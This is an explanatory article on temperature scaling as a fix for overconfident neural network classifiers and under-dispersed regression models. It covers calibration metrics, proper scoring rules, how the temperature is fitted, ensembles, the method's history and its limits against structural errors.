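# Temperature scaling for overconfident neural networks, and the errors it cannot repair

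## Calibration, overconfidence and predictions that are too narrow

Many neural networks attach a probability to each answer. A network that sorts photographs gives every possible label a probability, and a network that estimates blood pressure can give a range of plausible values around its estimate. People who act on these outputs need the probabilities to match what happens. If a network has 90% confidence in each of a thousand diagnoses, about 900 of them should be right. Modern networks are often too confident.

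Temperature scaling is a simple and widely used remedy. It leaves the trained network unchanged and divides its raw scores by one positive number, the temperature, before they become probabilities. A developer chooses that number using labelled examples held out from training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues named the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). For models that predict a quantity, the equivalent is to multiply every predicted standard deviation by a single factor.

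### How a network produces a probability

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be any real numbers, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. If an image classifier gives logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is cat, and its probability, 0.844, is the confidence of the prediction. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, while doubling all three widens the gaps and raises the probability of cat to 0.98.

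A regression model predicts a number instead of a class. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) describe a common design in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* and apply it to pulse signals of the kind a smartwatch records. The network outputs a mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of a variance $\sigma^2$, which together define a Gaussian bell curve. Using the logarithm keeps the variance positive. With a mean of 128 mmHg and a standard deviation of 6, the curve puts about 95% of its probability between 116 and 140. This curve is the model's predictive distribution for that patient, just as the list of three probabilities is its predictive distribution for the photograph.

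### Calibration and its measurement

Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days. The forecaster is calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70 of them. If it rains on only 55, the forecaster was overconfident. For a classifier the event in question is usually that the predicted class is correct, and calibration means that, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

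*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of calibration that covers all the classes. Among inputs with the same full list of predicted probabilities, each class must occur as often as predicted.

Calibration is different from being informative. A forecaster who quotes the yearly frequency of rain every single morning is calibrated and nearly useless.

A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. The analyst sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence there. A calibrated classifier gives points along the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes this into account, because it weights each bin's gap by the share of predictions in the bin:

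$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here is an invented set of 200 predictions in three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115, so stated confidence differs from observed accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average.

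That figure depends on where the bins lie. If 26 of the 40 predictions in the lowest bin had been correct, that bin would be underconfident by 0.15 and the ECE would be 0.135. Merging all three bins into one would reduce the ECE to 0.075 for the same predictions, because the opposite errors would partly cancel. Berta and colleagues point out that ECE also tends to be too high. Chance alone moves a bin's accuracy away from its confidence, and because ECE uses absolute values, deviations in either direction increase it. For a perfectly calibrated model, a bin of 25 predictions with confidence 0.8 has an expected gap of about 0.06.

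### Log loss, the Brier score and proper scoring rules

A forecaster who always predicts the yearly average has an ECE of about zero, so ECE alone is a poor target. Scoring rules instead give each prediction a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome.

Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0.22 when $p$ is 0.8, 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the result, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Its penalties for the same three cases are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.98. Log loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

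Both rules are proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected log loss of 0.611, while stating 0.9 gives 0.765 and stating 0.5 gives 0.693. The absolute difference between probability and result is not proper. For the same event, its expected value when stating $p$ is 0.7 − 0.4$p$, which is lowest at $p$ = 1, so it rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes counting wrong answers as proper but not strictly proper. Every forecast above one half has the same expected count, so accuracy cannot be used to detect overconfidence.

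The expected penalty under a proper score splits into a calibration error and a remainder. Berta and colleagues use the fact that the calibration error equals the largest reduction in that penalty achievable by applying any function to the model's own probabilities. Temperature scaling is limited to a much smaller family of functions, one for each temperature, so it removes the whole calibration error only if the best function belongs to that family.

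### Predictions that are too narrow

For a continuous outcome the corresponding fault is under-dispersion: predictive distributions that are too narrow for the errors actually made. One check divides each error by the standard deviation predicted for it, squares the result and averages over all $n$ predictions:

$$\chi^2_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

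The reduced chi-square is the average of the squared error divided by the predicted variance $\sigma^2$. It equals 1 when squared errors are as large as predicted on average. If it equals 4, errors are typically twice the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, writes the log loss of a Gaussian prediction as half the sum of the reduced chi-square, the average of $\ln \sigma^2$ and a constant. Increasing $\sigma$ shrinks the first term and raises the second, so a model cannot lower its loss just by predicting very large uncertainty.

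Weather forecasters usually make the comparison another way. They run a model many times with small variations and treat the scatter of this ensemble as the uncertainty. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on a machine-learning weather model, gives the standard formula for an ensemble of $M$ members:

$$\text{spread-skill ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{skill}}$$

Spread is the root mean square of the ensemble's standard deviation. Skill, despite its name, is the root mean square error of the ensemble mean, so a larger value is worse. The square root corrects for the slight noise in an average of only $M$ runs, and is 1.05 for ten members and 1.01 for fifty. A ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion. The global weather model in *FourCastNet 3* (2025) has ratios near 1, dipping below 1 at lead times between 24 and 200 hours. The short-range rain forecasts in *Physics-Guided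 Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) have a ratio of about 0.43, which means their errors are about 2.3 times the spread.

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, stress that a constant bias in the mean can lower the ratio and make an ensemble look under-dispersed even when its spread is right. If the errors in a temperature forecast have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, as predicted, but the forecast runs 3 degrees too warm on average, the root mean square error is 3.6 degrees and the ratio falls to 0.55.

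When every prediction has the same standard deviation, the two measures carry the same information. Ignoring the ensemble-size correction, a standard deviation of 2 and a root mean square error of 4 give a spread-skill ratio of 0.5 and a reduced chi-square of 4, which is 1 divided by 0.5 squared. When the standard deviations vary, the two measures can disagree. Suppose half the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and a root mean square error of 2, and the other half have 10 for both. The reduced chi-square is the average of 4 and 1, or 2.5, which clearly indicates under-dispersion. The spread-skill ratio is the square root of the average variance (50.5) divided by the average squared error (52), or 0.985, which is close to the ideal value of 1 because the wide predictions dominate both averages.

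This happens with real data too. Pernot applied both kinds of comparison to nine sets of predictions from chemistry and materials science, and they gave conflicting results for more than half. The comparison of averages was less reliable because a few very large predicted uncertainties could determine its result. Pernot therefore prefers the reduced chi-square, but warns that extreme errors can distort it too.

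### One fault in two settings

An overconfident classifier and an under-dispersed regression model both place too much probability on too few outcomes. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (2020) gives an example in which the correct distribution has a variance of 1/2 and an overconfident procedure produces one with the same centre but a variance of 1/4. The reduced chi-square is then 2. The procedure's 95% interval is the centre ± 0.98, but the true value has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the interval contains it only 83% of the time. "The value lies in this interval" is a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.83, so it would fall below the diagonal on a reliability diagram, as overconfident classifications do.

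A regression model has separate outputs for centre and width, so the width can change without moving the centre. In a classifier, however, probability taken from the top class must go to the other classes, and the logits determine each one's share.

### Why the check needs held-out data

Neither fault shows up reliably on the training data. A classifier with enough capacity, trained on log loss, will eventually label nearly every training example correctly. Guo and colleagues explain that training can then still reduce the loss by raising the confidence of those predictions. This looks harmless on the training set, where accuracy and confidence both approach 100%, but on new examples confidence still comes close to 100% while accuracy stays well below it.

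Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, followed this process in an image network learning to tell cars from trucks. Early in training, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though the network misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Later, the training ECE went to zero, and the test ECE rose until it was close to the test error rate. This is expected because a network that is almost fully confident in every prediction has an ECE about equal to its error rate.

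Regression models can also be overconfident, predicting too narrow a spread of outcomes. Fitting minimizes errors on the training data, so errors on new data are larger on average. Kim, Dean and Soma (2026), in *Mind the Residual Gap*, measured this difference for a network that adds fine detail to coarse wind maps. Its mean squared error was 0.55 on the training data and 4.29 on unseen data. A spread estimated from the training errors would be too narrow for the unseen data by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of the ratio.

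Developers therefore keep back a calibration set, which is labelled data not used in training, and fit the correction on it. Guo and colleagues allow developers to reuse the validation set with which they chose training settings, while Harris and colleagues call for a set separate from that one too. Developers need another set of examples to measure the result, because the correction will look slightly better than it is on the data used to fit it.

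### A common factor or something else

The rain forecasts' spread-skill ratio of 0.43 hardly changes with lead time, so multiplying every spread by about 2.3 would bring the ratio close to 1 at every lead time. Light and heavy rain might still need different factors.

One study of river forecasts found a different pattern, in which overconfidence grew with the predicted flow. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten versions of a network to predict daily flow in 269 river catchments in Western Canada and compared the spread of the ten predictions with their errors in 2013–2022. When they grouped the days by predicted flow, errors were 2.1 times the spread at the low end and 4.3 times at the high end. Errors can be expected to exceed the spread somewhat, because disagreement among ten similar networks leaves out measurement noise and any mistake they all share.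 But multiplying every spread by 2.1 would leave it half as wide as it should be for the highest flows, and multiplying by 4.3 would make it twice as wide as it should be on ordinary days. Gallant and Wilson conclude that no constant rescaling can correct the problem.

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence with a single number, and an error that no value of that number can remove is structural. The central question is when a model is overconfident by one common factor, as it roughly is across the lead times of the rain forecasts, and when its overconfidence has a structural cause, such as a wrong ranking, a wrong mean, a wrong shape or a spread learned from errors that were too small.

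## How the temperature of a classifier is fitted

Temperature scaling starts once training is over. The developer freezes the network's weights, runs it on every example in the calibration set, and stores the logits with the correct labels. A search then finds the temperature $T$ that gives these examples the lowest log loss. From then on, the software divides the logits of every new input by that $T$ before applying the softmax:

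$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and flattens the prediction. For an image with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, a temperature of 2 gives logits of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities move from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. With $K$ classes, every probability approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows, while the top class's probability approaches 1 as $T$ falls towards zero. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature never changes which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

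Fitting $T$ with log loss can correct overconfidence, even though classifiers usually train on log loss too and still come out overconfident. The fit adjusts one number using examples the network has never seen, while training adjusts a huge number of weights to examples it sees repeatedly. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) add in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that as the calibration set grows, the fit approaches the best match to the true probabilities that any single temperature can give.

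### Working from probabilities alone

Some developers can see only a model's final probabilities. They can still use the method, by raising each probability to the power $\beta = 1/T$, the inverse temperature, and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$p_k(\beta) = \frac{p_k^{\,\beta}}{p_1^{\,\beta} + \dots + p_K^{\,\beta}}$$

This gives exactly the same answer, because the logarithm of each probability is its logit minus a constant shared by every class, and subtracting a shared constant doesn't change the softmax output. In the cat example, $T = 2$ means taking the square roots of the probabilities, which are 0.919, 0.338 and 0.205. Dividing by their sum, 1.46, gives 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140 again. Heavy rounding can make the answers differ, because a probability stored as 0.00 remains zero at any temperature.

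If the published probabilities already include a temperature, the total temperature is that value multiplied by the newly fitted one. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives an example from Laya, a model that chooses among listed options. For one group of decisions, the software had already applied a temperature of 0.50, which sharpens predictions. The fit to the published probabilities implied a total temperature of 2.10, so the logits needed flattening instead.

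### An example with one level of confidence

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a confidence of 0.98 every time and is right on 85% of them. With two classes, the gap between the logits is the log-odds of the confidence, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The model's gap is logit(0.98) = 3.89, and a confidence of 0.85 would need a gap of logit(0.85) = 1.73. The temperature that turns one into the other is

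$$T = \frac{3.89}{1.73} \approx 2.24$$

This temperature also has the lowest log loss, because log loss is a proper score. The table compares four temperatures. "Actual log loss" is the loss on the calibration set. "Expected log loss" is what the loss would be if the model's probabilities were true.

| Temperature | Confidence | Expected log loss | Actual log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.098 | 0.604 |
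| 1.5 | 0.931 | 0.252 | 0.461 |
| 2.24 | 0.850 | 0.423 | 0.423 |
| 5 | 0.685 | 0.623 | 0.495 |

At a temperature of 1, the actual loss is six times the expected loss, which is a sign of overconfidence. At 5, the model is underconfident and does better than its own probabilities imply. The two losses are equal at a temperature of 2.24, where the actual loss is lowest.

### Why the search has one answer

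The losses match at the best temperature for any number of classes and any mixture of confidences. To see why, write the log loss on $n$ calibration examples as a function of $\beta$, where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ for example $i$ and $y_i$ is the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{iy_i}\right]$$

Its slope is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_k p_{ik}(\beta)\,z_{ik} - z_{iy_i}\right]$$

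The first term in the brackets is the example's average logit, weighted by the current class probabilities, and the second is the logit of the correct class. The second derivative of the loss is the variance of the logits under the same weights, averaged over the examples. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in $\beta$, and any local minimum a search finds is also a global minimum.

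The slope also explains the match between the two losses. The log loss for class $k$ is $\log\sum_j e^{\beta z_j} - \beta z_k$, and the first part is the same whichever class turns out to be correct. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the expected loss from the actual loss, leaving

$$\beta\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta} = \text{actual log loss} - \text{expected log loss}$$

At the minimum, the slope is zero and the actual loss equals the expected loss under the model's own probabilities. For an overconfident model, the actual loss is larger and the slope is positive, so lowering $\beta$, which means raising $T$, reduces the loss.

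The loss is generally not convex in $T$, because it levels off at $\log K$ when $T$ is very large. It still has only one minimum, since each $T$ corresponds to one $\beta$.

No finite, positive temperature is best in two cases. In the first, the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, which pushes $T$ to zero. In the second, the correct class's logit is, on average, no higher than the mean logit over all classes. The proof in *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) assumes that this second case does not occur. When it does, the slope is already zero or positive at $\beta = 0$, and the best available prediction is $1/K$ for every class. This would be surprising for a working classifier, so a developer who sees $T$ growing without limit should first check whether the labels are in the right order.

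### Solvers and software

Almost any one-dimensional search can fit the temperature. Guo and colleagues used a conjugate gradient solver, a method that follows the slope downhill. It took 10 iterations and a fraction of a second. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses bisection, which checks the slope in the middle of a range, discards the half that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats. Starting from the range −16 to 16, thirty steps locate $\ln \beta$ to within about 0.00000003. The Laya recipe tries 60 temperatures between 0.2 and 20.

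The Python library scikit-learn offers temperature scaling as a calibration method in *CalibratedClassifierCV*. According to Mattei and Loureiro, it finds the temperature with SciPy's implementation of Brent's method, a standard search for the minimum of a function of one variable.

The class obtains its calibration data by cross-validation. With `ensemble=True`, it splits the data several ways, trains a copy of the classifier on one part of each split, and calibrates that copy on the other part. It then averages the copies' probabilities. *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn*, by the developer who wrote the temperature option, reports that accuracy changed in early tests, although temperature scaling should leave it unchanged. The cause was the cross-validation, not the rounding errors or SciPy bug the developer had suspected, because an average of several classifiers can predict a different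 class from any one of them. With `ensemble=False`, the final classifier trains on all the data, and cross-validation only supplies held-out predictions for fitting $T$. Both settings train new copies of the classifier, so someone with a large finished network will usually prefer to store its logits and fit $T$ directly.

### Calibration sets that mislead the fit

If the classifier gets every calibration example right, raising its confidence always lowers the loss. The search then pushes $\beta$ towards infinity and $T$ towards zero, and the scaled model assigns a probability close to 1 to its top class for every input. This near-certainty is correct if the input determines the class and the network has learned the rule perfectly. More often, the calibration set is too small to include a mistake. A network that is right on 98% of new inputs has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 of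 them.

Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $\beta \le 1$, so that scaling can never make the model more confident than it was. The price is that a truly underconfident model stays underconfident. The alternative in *Rethinking Early Stopping* is a form of Laplace smoothing, which mixes the scaled prediction with a small share of the uniform one. With $N$ calibration examples,

$$p_k^{\text{smooth}} = \frac{N}{N+1}\,p_k(\beta) + \frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

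With 50 examples and ten classes, confidence cannot exceed 0.982 even if $\beta$ is infinite. The limit rises as the calibration set grows, so a perfect record on 5,000 examples justifies more confidence than one on 50.

Small calibration sets also make $T$ noisy when they do contain mistakes. The model with a confidence of 0.98 and a true accuracy of 85% will usually get between 78 and 92 of 100 sampled questions right. The fitted temperature is 3.1 if it gets 78 right and 1.6 if it gets 92 right. With 1,000 questions, the temperature usually falls between about 2.0 and 2.5. A developer can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the calibration set with replacement and fits $T$ to each. The Laya recipe does this 300 times and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

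Fitting the temperature on very few examples can raise the error rate. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, trained groups of four networks to classify molecules represented as graphs, and fitted one temperature for each group. When they held out only 1% of the training data for calibration, about 33 molecules, the average error rate was 25.2% with scaling and 19.2% without. A positive temperature cannot change the class that any one network predicts, and the standard error of 6 points suggests that the fit failed badly in some runs and not in others.

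Large calibration sets have a drawback too, because they leave fewer examples for training. For image networks in the same study, the error rate rose from about 4.1% with 1% of the data held out to 4.65% with 20% held out. Holding out 1–5% usually worked best.

Fitting $T$ on the training data would avoid this drawback, but the network makes hardly any mistakes there, so the fit runs into the zero-error problem and increases confidence instead of reducing it. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, tried fitting $T$ on training images they had altered in various ways, but did not get satisfactory results.

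Reusing the validation set is less risky. *Rethinking Early Stopping* reports that fitting the temperature and measuring the resulting loss on the same full validation set worked as well as more careful procedures, perhaps because a single parameter is hard to overfit. But that experiment was about deciding when to stop training, so separate test data is still needed.

### Matching average confidence to accuracy

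Log loss is not the only possible target. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature at which average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k\, p_{ik}(T) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{n}$$

Average confidence falls steadily from 1 to $1/K$ as $T$ rises, so whenever accuracy lies between those limits, exactly one temperature makes average confidence equal accuracy, and bisection can find it. But if the classifier gets every calibration example right, $T$ goes to zero.

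Both methods give 2.24 in the yes-or-no example, but they can disagree when confidence varies. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.85, while the other half have a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.75. Overall accuracy is 0.80. Expectation consistency gives $T$ = 1.71 and confidences of 0.907 and 0.693, which average 0.80 because the first is too high by the same amount as the second is too low. Minimizing log loss gives $T$ = 1.97 and confidences of 0.879 and 0.669, which average 0.774. The log-loss fit is closer to the actual accuracy for the confident half, because wide logit gaps have more weight in the slope, and further from it for the other half. No single temperature can fix both halves, since the confident half needs 2.24 and the other needs 1.26.

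On real images the choice has made little difference. Clarté and colleagues compared the methods on eight combinations of network and dataset:

| Network and dataset | $T$, log loss | $T$, expectation consistency | ECE before | ECE, log loss | ECE, expectation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, 100 classes | 1.44 | 1.44 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| DenseNet121, 10 classes | 1.78 | 1.86 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
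| VGG19, 100 classes | 2.14 | 2.28 | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

These three rows include the largest differences in ECE, half a percentage point. Expectation consistency never had a worse ECE, but the comparison is slightly biased towards it because ECE, like the method, compares confidence with accuracy. The Brier scores were almost identical.

The two methods differed more on artificial data. Clarté and colleagues generated labels from a known rule and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. When the true probabilities followed the smooth curve that logistic regression assumes, the two methods gave nearly the same ECE. When the true probabilities instead jumped between 0, one half and 1, the temperatures differed by up to about 30%, and expectation consistency had the lower ECE. Their explanation is that minimizing log loss amounts to assuming that a softmax at some temperature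 generated the labels, so it works less well when that assumption is false. They also argue that their condition is better founded because an ideal Bayesian predictor always satisfies it, but many poor predictors satisfy it too, including one that assigns every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The condition is best used as a check on the log-loss fit. If the two temperatures are far apart, one temperature probably does not suit all the predictions.

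### Scaling an ensemble

Many developers train several networks and average their probabilities, because such an ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. They can fit a temperature for each network before averaging, or one for the whole ensemble.

Calibrating each member of an ensemble separately tends to make the ensemble underconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) explains why. The ensemble's probability for its chosen class is the average of the members' probabilities for that class, and no member assigns any class more probability than its own top class. The ensemble's confidence therefore cannot exceed the members' average confidence, and it falls below that average whenever the members disagree about the top class. If the members' confidence matches their own accuracy, the ensemble's confidence will be too low when the ensemble is more accurate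 than its members.

Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with networks that sort images into 100 classes. The individual networks were right 70.8% of the time, and their ensemble was right 78.4% of the time.

| Procedure | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of unscaled networks | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Ensemble of separately scaled networks | 13.2% | 0.859 |
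| Average first, then fit one temperature | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Scaling each network made the members much better calibrated but made the ensemble's calibration much worse. Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence, and before scaling, their overconfidence had partly offset this.

Fitting the temperature to the ensemble's loss matters much more than whether scaling comes before or after averaging. Rahaman and Thiery conclude that scaling must come after averaging, but in their own tests, a single temperature applied to every member before averaging performed about as well when it was chosen to minimize the ensemble's log loss. This fit left the individual networks slightly overconfident, so that their average was nearly calibrated.

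Later studies also found that scaling before or after averaging makes little difference. With a shared temperature, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found nearly identical temperatures, log loss and ECE either way, although they ran the comparison with only one random seed. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found small differences, with scaling before averaging slightly better in most cases. Scaling after averaging has the practical advantage that it cannot change the ensemble's predicted class.

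Even a well-chosen temperature may add little to an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that a shared temperature improved the ECE for image, table and text classifiers, often modestly, but could worsen it for the molecule classifier. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that averaging improved calibration much more consistently than temperature scaling did. On one dataset, about cracks in materials, scaling before averaging gave much worse calibration than averaging alone. A developer should therefore measure the ensemble's calibration first and keep the temperature only if it helps on separate test data.

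### From Cox's test to a standard tool

Mattei and Loureiro trace the formula to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to check whether probabilities for yes-or-no events were calibrated. Cox fitted $\beta$ to the outcomes and tested whether it differed from 1. A value above 1 meant that the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough", and a value between 0 and 1 meant that they varied too much, as an overconfident model's do. Medical researchers still use versions of this test to check models that predict patients' risks.

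In 1999 John Platt turned a similar fit into a correction. Platt worked with support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities, and converted each score $z$ into a probability with two fitted numbers:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The number $a$ stretches or shrinks the scores, as $\beta$ does, and $b$ shifts them all towards one class. Platt fitted both numbers on the training data and replaced the labels 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range to limit overfitting. When $b$ is zero, Platt scaling is temperature scaling for two classes.

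The word "temperature" comes from physics. The softmax has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability that a system is in each of its possible states. Negative logits correspond to energies, and a hotter system spreads its probability over more states. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized the term in machine learning with their 2015 work on distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. A high temperature flattens the large network's outputs, so the small network can learn from the probabilities of the less likely classes as well as from the top one. People choose the temperature in distillation to help training, and in language models to control how varied the text is. Neither use requires the probabilities to match observed frequencies.

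In 2017, Guo and colleagues presented temperature scaling as the simplest extension of Platt scaling to many classes, alongside vector and matrix scaling, which have more parameters. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Cox's 1958 test had used the same formula only to detect miscalibration, while Guo and colleagues used the fitted number to correct it. They found that this often worked better than methods with many more parameters.

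## Why one number is often enough for a classifier

A single temperature can repair a classifier whose logits are all too large by roughly the same factor. Ordinary training tends to produce roughly this error.

### How training inflates the logits

Suppose a yes-or-no classifier answers every question with a gap of 3 between its two logits. The log loss is 0.049 when the answer is right and 3.05 when it is wrong. Doubling the logits changes these losses to 0.002 and 6.00. Training on examples that are all classified correctly therefore keeps enlarging the logits. But on new data where 15% of the answers are wrong, the same doubling raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.90.

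Guo and colleagues saw test error and test log loss diverge in a 110-layer ResNet, a deep image network, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. When the learning rate dropped tenfold at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), both measures fell at once. For the rest of training, the log loss got worse while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They also found that the best temperature rose throughout training. Scaling the logits alone would have left the error at 29%, so the network was still learning something useful as its confidence drifted away from its accuracy.

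Guo and colleagues then varied the design of their networks. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew with the number of layers and the width of each layer, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This result fits the explanation most directly, since smaller weights tend to give smaller logits. The researchers did not claim to have proved that any of these features causes overconfidence.

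LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, got 45% of the CIFAR-100 test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. The 110-layer ResNet got only 28% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%.

### Overconfidence without memorization

A model can be overconfident even when it is far too small to memorize its training data, as Bai, Mei and colleagues proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021). They studied logistic regression with $d$ inputs and a much larger number $n$ of training examples, whose labels were drawn from the kind of rule that the model assumes. The fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$. The proof assumes that $n$ and $d$ are both large and in a fixed ratio, and that the model is fitted without a penalty on the weights. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally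 likely.

The cause is noise in the estimated weights. Among inputs to which the model gives probability $p$, the true log-odds are

$$r \cdot \text{logit}(p) + \text{noise}$$

where $r$ is slightly below 1, because the estimated weights point in a slightly wrong direction and tend to be too large. The noise averages zero on the log-odds scale. Converting log-odds to probabilities flattens the high end, however, so the noise pulls the average probability further towards one half.

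The factor $r$ has exactly the effect of a temperature, and the noise has nearly the same effect. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Events with stated probabilities of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99 then happen with probabilities of 0.655, 0.842 and 0.972. Correcting each probability separately would require temperatures of 1.32, 1.31 and 1.29, so a single temperature of 1.3 is nearly right for all three.

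Bai and colleagues also found overconfidence outside the assumptions of their proof, when they fitted logistic regression to 25,000 photographs with 3,072 features each. But they showed that overconfidence is not universal by constructing a different curve for turning scores into probabilities. With that curve, the fitted model is slightly underconfident, though in their simulation this happened only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

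### The 2017 comparison of corrections

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other corrections on 19 pairs of network and dataset, 15 with images and 4 with text. They fitted each correction on validation data and measured ECE with 15 bins on separate test data.

Two of the alternatives extend temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so the new logit of class $k$ is $w_k z_k + b_k$. Matrix scaling lets every old logit influence every new one:

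$$z'_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, z_j + b_k$$

With 100 classes, vector scaling has 200 parameters and matrix scaling has 10,100. Histogram binning instead sorts predictions into bins and replaces each predicted probability with the frequency observed in its bin.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% |
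| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% | 2.24% | did not converge | 4.52% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.58% |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30% | 2.35% | 2.37% | 10.50% | 1.74% |
| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.10% | 3.60% |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% | 1.75% |

Matrix scaling failed on CIFAR-100 because it overfitted. It had about two parameters for each of the 5,000 validation images, and it raised the ResNet's test error from 27.8% to 38.8%. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it needed about a million parameters, with only 25,000 images to fit them. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it needed only 110 parameters and performed almost as well as temperature scaling. Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so the main problem was the number of parameters rather than the formula.

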